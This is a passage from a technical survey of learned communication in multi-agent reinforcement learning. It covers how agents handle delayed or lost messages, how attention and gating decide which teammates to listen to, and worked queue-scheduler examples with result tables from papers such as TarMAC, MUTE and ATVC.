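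Old readings also tend to have correlated errors. Two readings that are both three steps old miss the same three steps of drift, so their average has a variance of 3 + 0.25 = 3.25, while a product of experts would give 1.75.

### How an encoder can tell that a reading is old

An encoder that receives only the number 4 has to output the same variance whether the reading is current or three steps old. If half the readings are current, half are three steps old, and training compares the predictions with the true length, the best single variance is 2. Current readings then get a quarter of their proper weight, and old ones get 1.75 times theirs. To do better, the encoder needs an input that indicates the reading's age.

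A timestamp is the most direct clue to an observation's age, if the agents' clocks agree. It has to record when the sensor took the reading. If it records only when the sender sent the message, the receiver can correct for a late message but not for an observation that was already outdated when the sender received it.

A history of readings can also help an agent tell when its information is old. Two successive fresh readings would differ by a random amount with a variance of 2 (one step of drift plus two sensor errors), so an exact repeat suggests that no new reading has arrived. The history alone can't reveal a constant delay in a quantity that drifts at random, because the delayed sequence looks just like a current one, but the agent can detect the delay by observing when its own actions affect the readings. For example, if a scheduler sends jobs to a queue and the reading rises three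 steps later, the readings are about three steps old.

The last clue that a reading is old is disagreement with other readings. The difference between two current readings has a variance of 1, but the difference between a current reading and one that is three steps old has a variance of 4. A difference of four jobs is therefore about 200 times as likely when one reading is three steps old. The receiver can infer from such a difference that one of the readings is probably old, but not which one. An encoder that receives only its own agent's reading can't make this comparison.

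### What memory and prediction add

A recurrent network carries forward a summary of earlier inputs, so it can average out sensor noise. In the queue example, a Kalman filter, which makes the best possible use of all past readings, reduces the variance from 0.5 to 0.37 when the readings are current. When the readings are all three steps old, the filter reduces the variance only from 3.5 to 3.37, because memory cannot recover random changes that the agent has not yet observed.

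Delay adds less uncertainty when the scheduler can predict some of the changes. If its own jobs account for 0.8 of the variance added per step and it remembers how many it sent, only 0.2 per step remains uncertain. A reading three steps old then has a variance of 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1.

*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that a single agent with a fixed delay can choose well using only the last observed state and the actions it has taken since. However, including those actions increases the number of combinations the agent must learn about. With five actions and a delay of three steps, there are 125 times as many.

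In a team, this summary can leave out teammates' actions, which also change the state. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) prove in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a similar local summary is enough if no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the state. The schedulers violate this condition because they share queues, so a message about recent actions could be as useful to them as one about readings.

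Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, trained a network to reconstruct current observations from outdated ones. The agents exchange no learned messages. Each teammate or enemy that an agent sees can have a different delay, and the network receives these delays along with the observations. The version called Echo moves the outdated parts forward one step at a time until they should be current. The table shows win rates in percent on the StarCraft map 5m_vs_6m.

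| How the agents were trained | No delay | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without delays | 84.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With delays | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| With delays and some undelayed data | 58.1 | 80.2 | 57.2 | 3.0 |
| The same, with Echo | 81.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 | 44.7 |

In the last two rows, the value network receives the undelayed state throughout training, and the policy receives undelayed observations early on. At a delay of two steps, this extra information accounts for the whole recovery. Echo contributes at longer delays, including eight steps, which is longer than any delay used in training. Adding both an observation history and guidance from a teacher trained with shorter delays raised the win rate at eight steps to 51.8%.

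Prediction isn't always necessary, though. On an easier map, 3s_vs_5z, agents without Echo that saw undelayed observations early in training won 88.4% of battles at a delay of eight steps, compared with 80.0% for the full version of Echo. The network also receives the exact delays, so these results don't measure how well it would work if it had to infer them.

### Waiting for late messages

A receiver can wait for a late message, but then it acts later. Sintes and colleagues prove that delayed observations and delayed actions are equivalent for a team. The best achievable reward is the same whether agents act at once on observations that are k steps old or choose actions based on current observations, with each action taking effect k steps later. Fu and colleagues had stated that this equivalence can't hold for several agents. The new proof requires each agent to use its whole history of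 observations and actions, and to base its first k actions on the same information in both cases. In experiments, however, delayed actions were harder to learn with, because the algorithm had more trouble linking a reward to the action that caused it.

In *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022), agents learn how long to wait for messages when delays are shorter than one step. A network called TimeNet sets a timer based on the agent's observation and recent message delays. When the timer runs out, an attention network combines the messages that have arrived with the latest stored ones, and the agent acts. The waiting time counts as part of the action, so training favours a longer wait only where the expected message is worth more than a prompt response.

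In a simulated junction with four cars and an average delay of 10% of a step, DACOM had few collisions without greatly reducing the number of cars that reached their destinations. MADDPG, in which agents don't communicate, got more cars to their destinations but had many more collisions. ATOC, which sends messages through a central node, had fewer collisions than DACOM but also fewer arrivals.

In a chase game, Yuan and colleagues varied the average message delay from 10% to 90% of a step. DACOM earned the highest reward overall, but above 70% it did no better than MADDPG, which sends no messages, so DACOM's messages were almost useless at those delays. A fixed timer protected another method, ACML, from long waits in slow networks but reduced its reward in fast ones. DACOM's lead over the methods with a central node comes partly from the test's setup, because Yuan and colleagues assigned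 those methods longer delays, such as 40% of a step when direct messages took 30% on average.

### Messages that are several steps old

When delays last several steps, agents usually have to act on old messages. Song, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoDe*, try to keep old messages useful by including the sender's "intent", on the reasoning that a plan usually stays valid longer than a position. The intent is a vector drawn from a Gaussian that a variational encoder outputs. Training makes it predict the sender's next few actions and discourages sudden changes in it. Each message also contains a summary of the sender's history and a timestamp.

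The receiver first gives sender j an attention weight αⱼ based on how well their intents match. It then discounts this weight by the message's age Δt in steps:

α̂ⱼ = αⱼ · γ^Δt, with γ between 0 and 1

If γ is 0.9, a message that is three steps old keeps 73% of its weight. In the queue example it should keep 14%, and a message about a wall that never moves should keep all its weight, so no single discount suits both. Training doesn't help to choose γ either, because Song and colleagues train without delays, and without delays the discount is always 1.

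The discounted weights no longer sum to one, so an agent relies more on itself when all its messages are old. Song and colleagues consider this a drawback and use it to explain why CoDe does slightly worse when all delays are equal. The variance calculation suggests that the agent should rely more on itself if the information in those messages really is out of date.

Experiments on six StarCraft maps compared CoDe with four older methods, using fixed delays of three and five steps and random delays averaging three and five. CoDe had the highest average win rate in 20 of the 24 comparisons. With a fixed delay of five steps, it won 87.3% of battles on the map 2s3z_vs_1ul, where the next best method won 32.8%. On 1o_2r_vs_4r, it won 52.3% and T2MAC won 55.1%.

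The age discount contributes only a small part of this. On three maps with random delays averaging three steps, removing it lowered the win rate by 3.6 to 5.2 points, which is about the normal variation in the results. Removing the matching of intents lowered it by 8.4 to 26.5 points. Training the intents to predict actions and change smoothly helped mainly when there were delays, which supports the idea of sending plans. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) uses a similar idea in MARC, which trains messages to reduce uncertainty about future states. MARC is designed for channels that lose or compress messages.

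Random delays can also make information arrive out of order, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out. CoDe therefore discards any message older than one that has already arrived. A receiver that multiplies beliefs could instead keep each teammate's latest message and add the expected drift to that message's variance at every step. If the drift adds 1 per step, a message with a variance of 0.5 would have a variance of 3.5 after three steps without a replacement.

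### Filling in lost messages

*Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) prepares agents for lost messages by randomly deleting whole messages during training, so the policy has to learn actions that work with incomplete information. Losses also do less harm when the environment preserves the information in a message. In *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), an agent learned to reach its target even though 25% of the messages were lost, perhaps because it could observe its own velocity and keep moving in the same direction.

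Another approach is to estimate the missing information. Corder, Vindiola and Decker (2019), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference*, use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial data and a second network learns to distinguish them from real data. During training, they hide some agents' observations, and the generator estimates them from the rest. At run time, it estimates the observations of teammates that are out of range.

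This raised the reward considerably in a game where two agents hide a goal from an opponent by standing at fixed landmarks. It helped slightly when agents had to spread out over landmarks, and did slightly worse than no inference when three agents chased a faster one. Corder and colleagues attribute this pattern to the generator's lack of memory. It makes a new guess at every step without using the previous one, so it works better when teammates stay in place than when they are in a chase.

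MARO (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022, *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) adds this memory. Each agent runs its own copy of a recurrent network that predicts how every agent's observation will change, and uses the predictions to replace observations that don't arrive. The table shows returns averaged over channels that deliver anywhere from none to all of the observations. In HearSee, one agent knows where a landmark is and the other knows where both agents are. In SpreadXY-4, each of four agents sees only horizontal or only vertical positions.

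| Method | HearSee | SpreadXY-4 | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | −62.2 | −1116.9 | 0.55 |
| Trained without losses, gaps set to zero | −67.4 | −1196.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained with random losses, gaps set to zero | −29.2 | −1112.1 | 0.58 |
| The same, with a flag for each gap | −29.1 | −1149.7 | 0.59 |
| MARO | −28.8 | −827.4 | 0.44 |

Agents trained without message loss did worse than silent agents in all three tasks, probably because they treated the zeros that replaced lost messages as real observations. MARO did far better than the other methods in SpreadXY-4 but worse than silent agents in the foraging task, where training it with random losses raised its return to 0.60. All observations get through at the first step of every run, which makes the test easier. In HearSee, for example, the landmark doesn't move, so an agent that remembers the first message already knows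 where to go.

In *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026) train MARO's predictor to concentrate on what successful agents do. They weight each training example in proportion to max(0, 1 + A), where A is how much better the team's action turned out than the value function predicted. When no messages arrived, this weighting improved the return in HearSee from −102.6 to −37.5, compared with about −24 when all messages arrived. In SpreadXY-4 it improved the return from −1264 to −1134, which is no better than the −1117 of Santos and colleagues' silent agents, although the two papers' training settings may differ. In two of the five tasks, the original predictor already did as well without messages as with them, so there was nothing to gain.

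MARO's predictor outputs a Gaussian for each change, and the variance estimates how uncertain the prediction is. But the policy receives only the filled-in observation, without any indication that it is a guess or how many steps ago the last real one arrived. The encoder that isn't given the delay has the same flaw. A receiver that multiplies beliefs could also use the predicted variance, so that a guess has less influence the longer it has been since a teammate's last message.

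## Choosing whom to listen to

A receiver often has good reason to ignore a message. The message may be out of date, repeat evidence the receiver already has, or concern a queue the receiver doesn't use. Agents can learn to choose whom to listen to in two ways. They can give each message an attention weight, a learned non-negative number that represents its relative importance, with the weights in a group summing to one. They can also use partner selection, a yes-or-no decision about which agents' messages to request, send or use.

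### Dot-product attention

In dot-product attention, the receiver's network outputs a query q, a vector that represents what the receiver is looking for. Each sender j transmits a value vⱼ, which is the content of the message, and a key kⱼ, which indicates what the content is about. The receiver scores each message by multiplying the query and the key component by component and adding the products. A softmax function turns the scores into weights:

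αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of components in the query, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many components. The receiver then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose scheduler B needs information mostly about queue 2 and a little about queue 3, so its query is (3, 1). Scheduler A reports four jobs in queue 2, and scheduler C reports one job in queue 3.

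| Sender | Key | Score | Score / √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.80 | (4, 0) |
| C | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.20 | (0, 1) |

B's combined input is (3.22, 0.20). The first number no longer equals the length of queue 2 because the weight has scaled it down, so B's policy network has to learn to interpret such mixtures. In a trained system, the components rarely have such clear meanings.

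Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If both scores fell by the same amount, the weights would still be 0.80 and 0.20, even if neither message were useful any more. A receiver can avoid this problem by including its own message in the group, so that most of the weight can go to its own message instead.

### Weighting, discarding and asking

Papers use the words "attention" and "selection" for operations that have very different effects on network traffic.

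| Operation | When the choice happens | Effect on bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighting messages | After they arrive | None |
| Discarding some messages | After they arrive | None, though the receiver has less to process |
| Deciding whom to ask, or whether to send | Before transmission | Unwanted messages never enter the channel |

*Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes hard attention, a binary decision about whether to communicate, from soft attention, which sets how much each message counts. The paper's example, G2ANet, uses both in turn. A hard decision saves bandwidth only if the agents make it before they transmit.

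Asking also uses bandwidth. If an agent has nine teammates whose messages contain 10,000 numbers each, receiving every message takes 90,000 numbers. If the agent instead sends each teammate a request of 16 numbers, gets back one score from each, and fetches only the best message, the total is 10,153. With messages of 32 numbers, the totals are 288 and 185, so the reduction is much smaller, and fetching several messages would cancel it. The agent also has to wait for replies before it can act.

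### Why a yes-or-no choice blocks the gradient

If a gate sends a message whenever a score s is positive, raising s from 0.20 to 0.21 changes neither the message nor the reward. The derivative is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where it doesn't exist, so backpropagation gives no indication of whether to raise or lower s. There are three common ways around this.

**Policy-gradient gates.** The gate sends at random with probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). After drawing g (1 for sending, 0 for silence) and observing reward R, the algorithm changes s in proportion to (R − b)(g − p), where b is a baseline such as the average reward. These updates are correct on average but noisy. Suppose p is 0.5 and the message raises the expected reward from 0.6 to 1.0. The true slope of expected reward with respect to s is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. If everything else in the environment makes R vary with a standard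 deviation of 2, each estimate of the slope has an error of about 1. Averaging about 100 samples reduces the error to about 0.1, which is still as large as the slope.

**Straight-through Gumbel-softmax.** This method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

y = σ((s + ln u − ln(1 − u)) / τ),

where σ is the logistic function and τ is a temperature. The agent sends the message if y exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability p. The backward pass, however, uses the slope of y instead of the slope of the rounded choice. With s = 0.2, u = 0.6 and τ = 0.5, y is 0.77, so the agent sends the whole message, and the slope is 0.35 instead of zero. To choose among several partners, the method adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each partner's score and picks the highest. The gradient is usually less noisy than a policy gradient because it uses the way the receiver's output depends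 on the message. But it is biased, since it belongs to a smooth gate that the agents never actually use.

The agents train with attention over all messages, then keep only those with the highest weights at run time. Gradients can reach every message during training, but the policy later has to work with inputs it hasn't seen. In the example above, dropping C's message changes B's input from (3.22, 0.20) to (3.22, 0), which is probably harmless. But if ten messages had weights of 0.1 each, keeping two would remove 80% of the total weight. DIAL has a similar mismatch when it rounds its messages to single bits at run time.

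### From ATOC to TarMAC

*Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang and Lu, 2018) introduced ATOC, a system in which a classifier network reads an agent's hidden vector every 15 steps and estimates whether communication would help. If so, the agent starts a group with a limited number of teammates that it can see. It prefers teammates not yet in a group, then members of other groups, then agents that have started their own, choosing the nearest within each category. A recurrent network combines the group's hidden vectors and returns an updated vector to each member. An agent in two groups takes part in them one after the other, so it carries information from the first to the second.

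ATOC therefore learns when to communicate, while a fixed distance rule decides with whom. To train the gate, ATOC uses a value network to compare the actions that the group's members chose after communicating with those they would have chosen alone. At the end of each episode, it rescales the differences in value so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and the gate learns to predict these labels. Because the labels are relative, the gate can learn to prevent communication that helps. If communication improved the value by 2, 3 and 4 on an episode's three occasions, the labels would be 0, 0.5 and 1, and the gate would learn to prevent communication on the first.

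In a test with 50 agents and 50 landmarks, each agent saw only the three nearest agents and four landmarks. ATOC reached a higher average reward than both CommNet and a version of ATOC without communication.

SchedNet, introduced in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2019), is designed for shared radio channels on which only a few agents can transmit at once. Each agent computes a priority from its own observation, and the k agents with the highest priorities broadcast to everyone. Wi-Fi's method for sharing a channel can carry out this ranking without a central controller. Because the ranking has no useful gradient, SchedNet trains a critic to predict the team's future reward from the true state and the priorities. It then adjusts the priorities in the direction that the critic predicts will increase the reward.

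In one test, four predators searched for a moving prey, and only one of them could broadcast at each step. Agent 1 saw a 5 × 5 area and the others saw 3 × 3. SchedNet did 43% better than agents that took turns, and it chose agent 1 to broadcast in 14 of 25 sampled steps. A simple rule favouring agent 1, which always has the widest view, might capture much of this gain. Choosing the sender at random, weighted by priority, did only about as well as taking turns. In a second task, where each of two agents could see only the other's situation, SchedNet beat taking turns by 32%.

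IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar also published in 2019, adds a gate to CommNet's averaging of messages. Each agent uses its hidden vector to decide whether to send a message, and learns this decision by policy gradient. IC3Net gives each agent its own reward, so it can also handle agents with conflicting interests. Its gate and SchedNet's priorities both depend on what the sender knows, not on what a particular receiver needs.

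*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) took the receiver's needs into account. Every agent broadcasts a key of 16 numbers and a value of 32. At the next step, each receiver applies dot-product attention to all the messages, including its own. Because the system makes no hard choices, gradients flow through all of it, but it saves no bandwidth.

The table shows success rates in percent. In the first two tasks, four agents search a 50 × 50 image for coloured shapes. For the junction, the column for averaged messages gives CommNet's result.

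| Task | No messages | Averaged messages | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four agents look for red | 83.6 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Agents look for red, red, green and blue | 69.1 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Find a fireplace in a simulated house | 62.1 | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| Four connected traffic junctions | 74.1 | 78.9 | 84.6 |

Attention made no difference when all the agents had the same goal, since news of a red shape was equally useful to everyone. It seems to have helped when their goals differed, although the gain of 3.4 points isn't much larger than the standard errors of 2.1 and 2.5. At the junctions, a second round of messages before each action raised the success rate from 84.6% to 97.1%, a larger gain than attention provided.

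Das and colleagues also combined the two approaches by replacing IC3Net's average with attention, so each agent decides whether to send a message and how much weight to give each message it receives. Ten predators on a 20 × 20 grid needed 52.4 steps to reach a stationary prey with IC3Net alone, 41.7 with the combination, and 35.6 when the combination used two rounds of messages.

### Requests before messages

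A receiver can also start the exchange. In Variance Based Control, a method from 2019, an agent asks for information only when its two best actions have nearly equal values. As Amato explains, teammates reply only if their message would change the comparison. Scheduler B would ask if it valued queue 2 at −0.30 and queue 3 at −0.32, but not if the values were −0.10 and −0.90. The method can fail when an agent's reading is old, because the agent can find a wide gap between two actions and choose the wrong one without asking.

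Liu, Tian and colleagues (2020) designed *Who2com*, a handshake for robots that share camera views. A robot with a degraded sensor sends out a compressed request. The other robots reply with scores for how well their own information matches it, and the first robot uses the scores to choose whose full data to receive. When the task was to label each part of an image with the kind of object it shows, the handshake was about 20% more accurate than decentralized baselines, and about as accurate as centralized methods while using a quarter of their bandwidth. The method in a companion paper, *When2com* (2020), also learns which robots should form a group and when they should communicate at all, and it reduced bandwidth on two perception tasks.

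Learning whom to ask is easier in perception tasks, because every training image is labeled with the right answer and a bad choice of partner is immediately apparent. *Be My Eye* (2026) points out that methods for these tasks mainly optimize perception rather than the actions that follow. A better view of an empty corridor improves the labels but may not change where the robot goes. *Be My Eye* instead trains one robot's visual messages on the actions of the robot that receives them.

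### The trouble with a fixed threshold

The simplest way to turn attention weights into a selection is to keep every message whose weight exceeds a threshold. But because the weights sum to one, a threshold's effect depends on the size of the group. With a threshold of 0.3, at most three messages can pass, since four such weights would sum to more than 1.2. The table shows what happens when all messages are equally relevant.

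| Number of messages | Weight of each | Messages kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A fourth useful message thus makes the receiver discard all four. A designer who tunes the threshold on a small team and then adds agents can shut down communication without changing any of the networks.

The same problem affects attempts to measure attention. Das and colleagues studied junctions with up to 20 cars and counted how many cars received an attention weight above 0.1. This count correlated moderately (0.49) with the number of cars present. However, the count can never exceed nine, and it would be zero if an agent paid equal attention to all 20 cars.

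Keeping the k messages with the highest weights avoids the dependence on group size, but the receiver keeps k messages even when none is useful. A threshold of 1/n for n messages adapts to the group's size, but when the weights are nearly equal, tiny differences decide which messages pass.

*TarMAC-Sigmoid*, a variant described in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), scores each message separately:

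αⱼ = σ(w · (q · kⱼ) + b),

where w and b are learned numbers. Four relevant messages can now all have a weight of 0.9, and a new arrival doesn't change the others. The paper introduced this version because TarMAC performed poorly or failed to train in some of its experiments. Its disadvantage is that the weights no longer have a fixed total, so a policy trained with three messages may receive a much larger input when there are twenty.

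### Learning what a message is worth

Two recent methods estimate how much each message helps and use the estimate to train agents when to stay silent. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, COCOM. Each agent first infers a "consensus", a summary of the team's situation, from its own history. During training, a variational encoder with access to the true state and everyone's actions produces a reference summary, which the agents learn to match. Their messages should then add only what the consensus lacks.

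In COCOM, a gate takes the agent's message and consensus as input and either broadcasts the message or blocks it. This choice is not differentiable, so the gate is trained as a classifier. The label is 1 if the message raises the average value of teammates' best actions by more than a set margin. Receivers use attention to combine the messages that arrive.

This label can wrongly penalize messages that carry bad news. Suppose scheduler B values queue 2 at −0.2 and queue 3 at −0.5, then learns from A's message that queue 2 is full, which lowers its value to −1.0. B's best value falls from −0.2 to −0.5, so the label is 0. But without the message, B would have chosen queue 2 and got −1.0, so the message improved its result by 0.5. A better label would compare B's choices with and without the message, using the same fully informed values for both.

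In one recorded episode of the Hallway task, where three agents have to reach a goal simultaneously, COCOM agents moved without sending messages and opened their gates only near the goal. QMIX, which doesn't use communication, did worst on this task. TMC, another method that prunes messages, cut so many that it struggled to complete the task. COCOM also outperformed the other methods on six StarCraft maps, where sending everything sometimes reduced the win rate. On the two maps where Li and colleagues measured traffic, COCOM sent less than TMC and MAIC, which also prunes messages. These results support the system as a whole, but don't show how much of the gain comes from the gate and how much from the consensus.

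Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, train agents to communicate freely first and then to stop sending messages that don't matter. They argue that agents otherwise have to learn cooperation and silence at the same time, and may give up useful messages to avoid a penalty. Training has three stages:

1. For 2 million steps, the agents learn with unrestricted messages.
2. For half a million steps, an attention network learns to predict each message's value. The target is the team's estimated reward for its actual actions minus the estimate for the actions that the receivers would have chosen without that message. Both estimates come from the same value function, which avoids COCOM's problem with bad news.
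3. For 1.5 million steps, a penalty shrinks low-value messages towards zero, while a second penalty keeps each agent's action values close to those it had with full communication.

The threshold for a low-value message is a multiple of the running average of predicted values, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of agents. The table gives results for four of the ten tasks. MASIA uses full communication, and MAPPO uses none.

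| Task | MUTE's success rate | Share of messages MUTE sends | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallway | 100% | about 1% | MASIA: 100% |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 94% | under 5% | MASIA: about 94% |
| StarCraft, Corridor | 73% | about 1% | MAPPO: 77% |
| StarCraft, Zerg 10 vs 10 | 55% | 2% | MASIA: 49% |

On another StarCraft map, 1o_2r_vs_4r, MUTE needed about 20% of the messages to match MASIA. On Terran 10 vs 10, other methods did better than MUTE. Saving messages is sometimes easy. On Corridor, for example, agents that never communicate do just as well.

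The most convincing evidence for the value estimates comes from comparing them with random choice when deciding which messages to remove. On the map 1o_10b_vs_1r, the win rate was about 80% when the estimates guided the choice and about 50% when it was random. Without the second penalty, the win rate on MMM2 fell from about 95% to below 30%.

Zuo and colleagues also deleted messages at random after training and found that MUTE held up best on all ten tasks. They take this as evidence that MUTE keeps the messages that matter. On MMM2, however, it still won about 90% of battles when the channel lost nearly 80% of messages. If the messages MUTE keeps were essential, losing most of them should have done more harm. It seems more likely that during the third stage the agents learned to manage almost without messages.

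Valuing messages one at a time can also mislead when two agents send the same information. Suppose the team expects a reward of 10 if at least one of the two messages arrives and 4 if neither does. Removing either message alone leaves the expected reward at 10, so each appears worthless, although removing both lowers the reward by 6. Zuo and colleagues argue that the second penalty makes the agents keep one of the two, but acknowledge that their estimator may miss interactions within larger groups of messages.

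### Communicating when beliefs differ

Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, replaces IC3Net's learned gate with a comparison of beliefs. Each agent's network turns its hidden vector into a probability distribution b over eight categories. Agent i communicates with agent j when

KL(bᵢ ‖ bⱼ) > ε,

where both beliefs are from the previous step and ε is a fixed threshold. The gate itself has nothing to learn, so it avoids the blocked gradient. The table shows results for predators with narrow views searching for a stationary prey on a 20 × 20 grid.

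| Gate | Average steps | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IC3Net | 75.3 | 31% |
| KL gate, ε = 0.1 | 75.5 | 28% |
| KL gate, ε = 0.3 | 74.2 | 35% |
| KL gate, ε = 0.5 | 73.8 | 42% |
| KL gate, ε = 1.0 | 75.6 | 35% |

The best threshold raised the success rate by 11 points, but the difference in steps is no larger than the variation between training runs, and picking the best of four thresholds after seeing the results tends to exaggerate the gain. The baseline is also weak. Kaman could not reproduce IC3Net's published average of 52.4 steps, which is far better than any result in the table. On a 10 × 10 grid, the KL gate did not improve on IC3Net. Its best average was 27.3 steps, compared with 27.2, and its success rate was lower at every threshold.

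In a third task, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, the gate stayed open all the time. The system still earned more than IC3Net at thresholds of 1.0 and above. That gain can't come from choosing when to communicate. Kaman attributes it to better internal representations.

The gate also has two practical difficulties. To calculate the divergence, agent i needs agent j's last belief before it has received any message from j. Agent j therefore has to send eight probabilities in advance, at every step and for every pair. This is less data than a hidden vector of 128 numbers, but it is in effect another handshake. The other difficulty is the start of an episode. All agents begin with the same uniform belief, so the divergence is zero and, by the formula, the gate stays closed. Kaman writes the opposite, that all agents communicate at the first step because their beliefs are identical.

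A deeper problem with the KL gate is that it detects conflicts between beliefs but misses independent evidence that supports the same belief. In the earlier queue example, suppose schedulers A and B both read "full". Both then put the probability that the queue is full at 0.75, so the divergence is zero and neither sends anything. If their errors are independent, sharing the readings would raise the probability to 0.90.

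### Different partners, different beliefs

Gates also make silence informative, as jamming did in the earlier robot example. Suppose A sends a message only when it reads queue 2 as "full". If the channel is reliable, B can infer from A's silence that the reading was "not full", and should lower its probability that queue 2 is full from 0.5 to 0.125. A policy trained with the gate may learn to do this, but a product of experts that leaves out missing messages would keep the probability at 0.5.

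Selective messages can also help one agent while leaving the team uncoordinated. Suppose queue 2 is full and queue 3 has one free place. A tells only B, which had planned to use queue 2 and now switches to queue 3. C doesn't know about the message, so it still expects B to use queue 2 and also sends a job to queue 3. One job is lost there instead of at queue 2. If A had told C as well, C could have chosen queue 1.

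Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman measure this kind of failure as action inconsistency, which occurs when agents choose different joint plans. Each robot considers what its teammate might have observed but not shared, and works out which joint plan is most likely to be best given everyone's data. It then repeats the reasoning from the teammate's side to estimate whether both will choose the same plan. If a plan chosen this way is too unlikely to be the best one, the robot communicates. After the robots have settled on a plan, a second rule can trigger more sharing if the missing data would greatly change the expected result.

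This was tested with two robots looking for fires on a 4 × 4 grid. Each robot had two observations that the other lacked, and they planned four times. The table gives the averages over 75 runs.

| Method | Inconsistent choices | Communication used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 50% | 0% |
| Sharing when the plan is uncertain | 25% | 12.5% |
| The same, with more sharing after planning | 25% | 62.5% |
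| Full sharing | 0% | 100% |

A little communication at the right time halved the number of inconsistent choices. Five times as much improved what the robots knew about the fires but did not reduce inconsistent choices further. The returns, evaluated with all the data, differed by less than their spread across runs, so the experiment shows a clearer effect on agreement than on performance.

This approach needs a known model of the environment, and the number of possible histories grows quickly with the amount of unshared data. Most learned systems therefore can't use it directly. A simpler safeguard is to broadcast each selected message to the whole team, as SchedNet does, so that every agent receives the same messages. Pairwise selection can save more bandwidth when each link carries its own traffic, but then no agent can assume that its teammates have received the same messages it has.

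## A complete system: schedulers sharing beliefs about queues

The attention-based variational communication model (ATVC) combines a variational encoder, a product of experts and attention. Jia and colleagues published it in 2022 and tested it on the three schedulers and three queues from the earlier examples.

ATVC is an early design, but it is small enough to follow from the agents' first reading to their final action. Other researchers have since developed parts of it further. Duan and colleagues fit variational messages into much smaller channels, and Pina and colleagues use attention that depends on the agents' observations as well as their messages. Tahir, who co-designed ATVC, used different methods for large networks in the main chapters of a dissertation, *Scalable Planning in Large Multi-Agent Queuing Systems* (2024).

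### From a reading to a routing decision

Every ΔT, each scheduler sends out all the jobs it has received since it last sent jobs out. Suppose scheduler B must divide its jobs between queues 2 and 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the latent variable z be the length of queue 2, with a prior mean of 2 and variance of 4. In ATVC, z is a vector whose components may not have such a clear meaning. The numbers below are invented.

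1. **Encoding.** Each scheduler's encoder turns its readings into a Gaussian. A's has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and B's has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4. C can't see queue 2, so its Gaussian is vague, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 10.
2. **Sending.** Schedulers that share a queue send each other their Gaussians. In this small network every pair shares a queue, so everyone sends to everyone.
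3. **Attention.** B's attention module computes uⱼ = tanh(W[μⱼ, σⱼ] + b) for each Gaussian and takes the dot product of uⱼ with a learned "context vector" g. If the scores are 1.5 for A, 1.2 for B and 0 for C, a softmax gives weights of 0.51, 0.38 and 0.11.
4. **Selection.** B keeps the Gaussians whose weight exceeds 0.3, which are A's and its own.
5. **Multiplication.** B multiplies these two Gaussians and the prior. The result has a mean of 3.17 and a variance of 0.67.
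6. **Sampling.** B draws a value from this distribution, for example z = 3.5.
7. **Routing.** A network called the action head turns z into a split of the waiting jobs, perhaps 30% to queue 2 and 70% to queue 3.

Sampling at run time adds noise to the decision, but the noise may be useful. Two schedulers with the same belief will usually draw different values of z, so they are less likely to send their jobs to the same place. Jia and colleagues did not compare sampling with using the mean.

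The paper also doesn't fully explain the multiplication step. All schedulers use the same encoder. If its input is just two queue lengths, A's first number describes queue 1 and B's first number describes queue 2, so the product could merge beliefs about different queues. To prevent this, the encoder would need to know which queues the readings come from, but the paper mentions no such input. In places, the paper describes the combined Gaussian as a belief about a single queue, which would avoid the problem.

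### The training loss

During training, z also goes to a value head, which estimates the team's future reward, and to a decoder, which predicts the true state of the queues. The loss adds up the errors of all three networks:

L = L_PPO + κ · L_VAE

L_PPO = −E[min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)] + (V(z) − target)²

L_VAE = −E[log p(s ∣ z)] + λ · KL(q(z ∣ O) ‖ p(z))

Here κ and λ are weights, and O stands for the observations the combined belief is based on. Lower is better for every term here, whereas Jia and colleagues write some terms as quantities to maximize.

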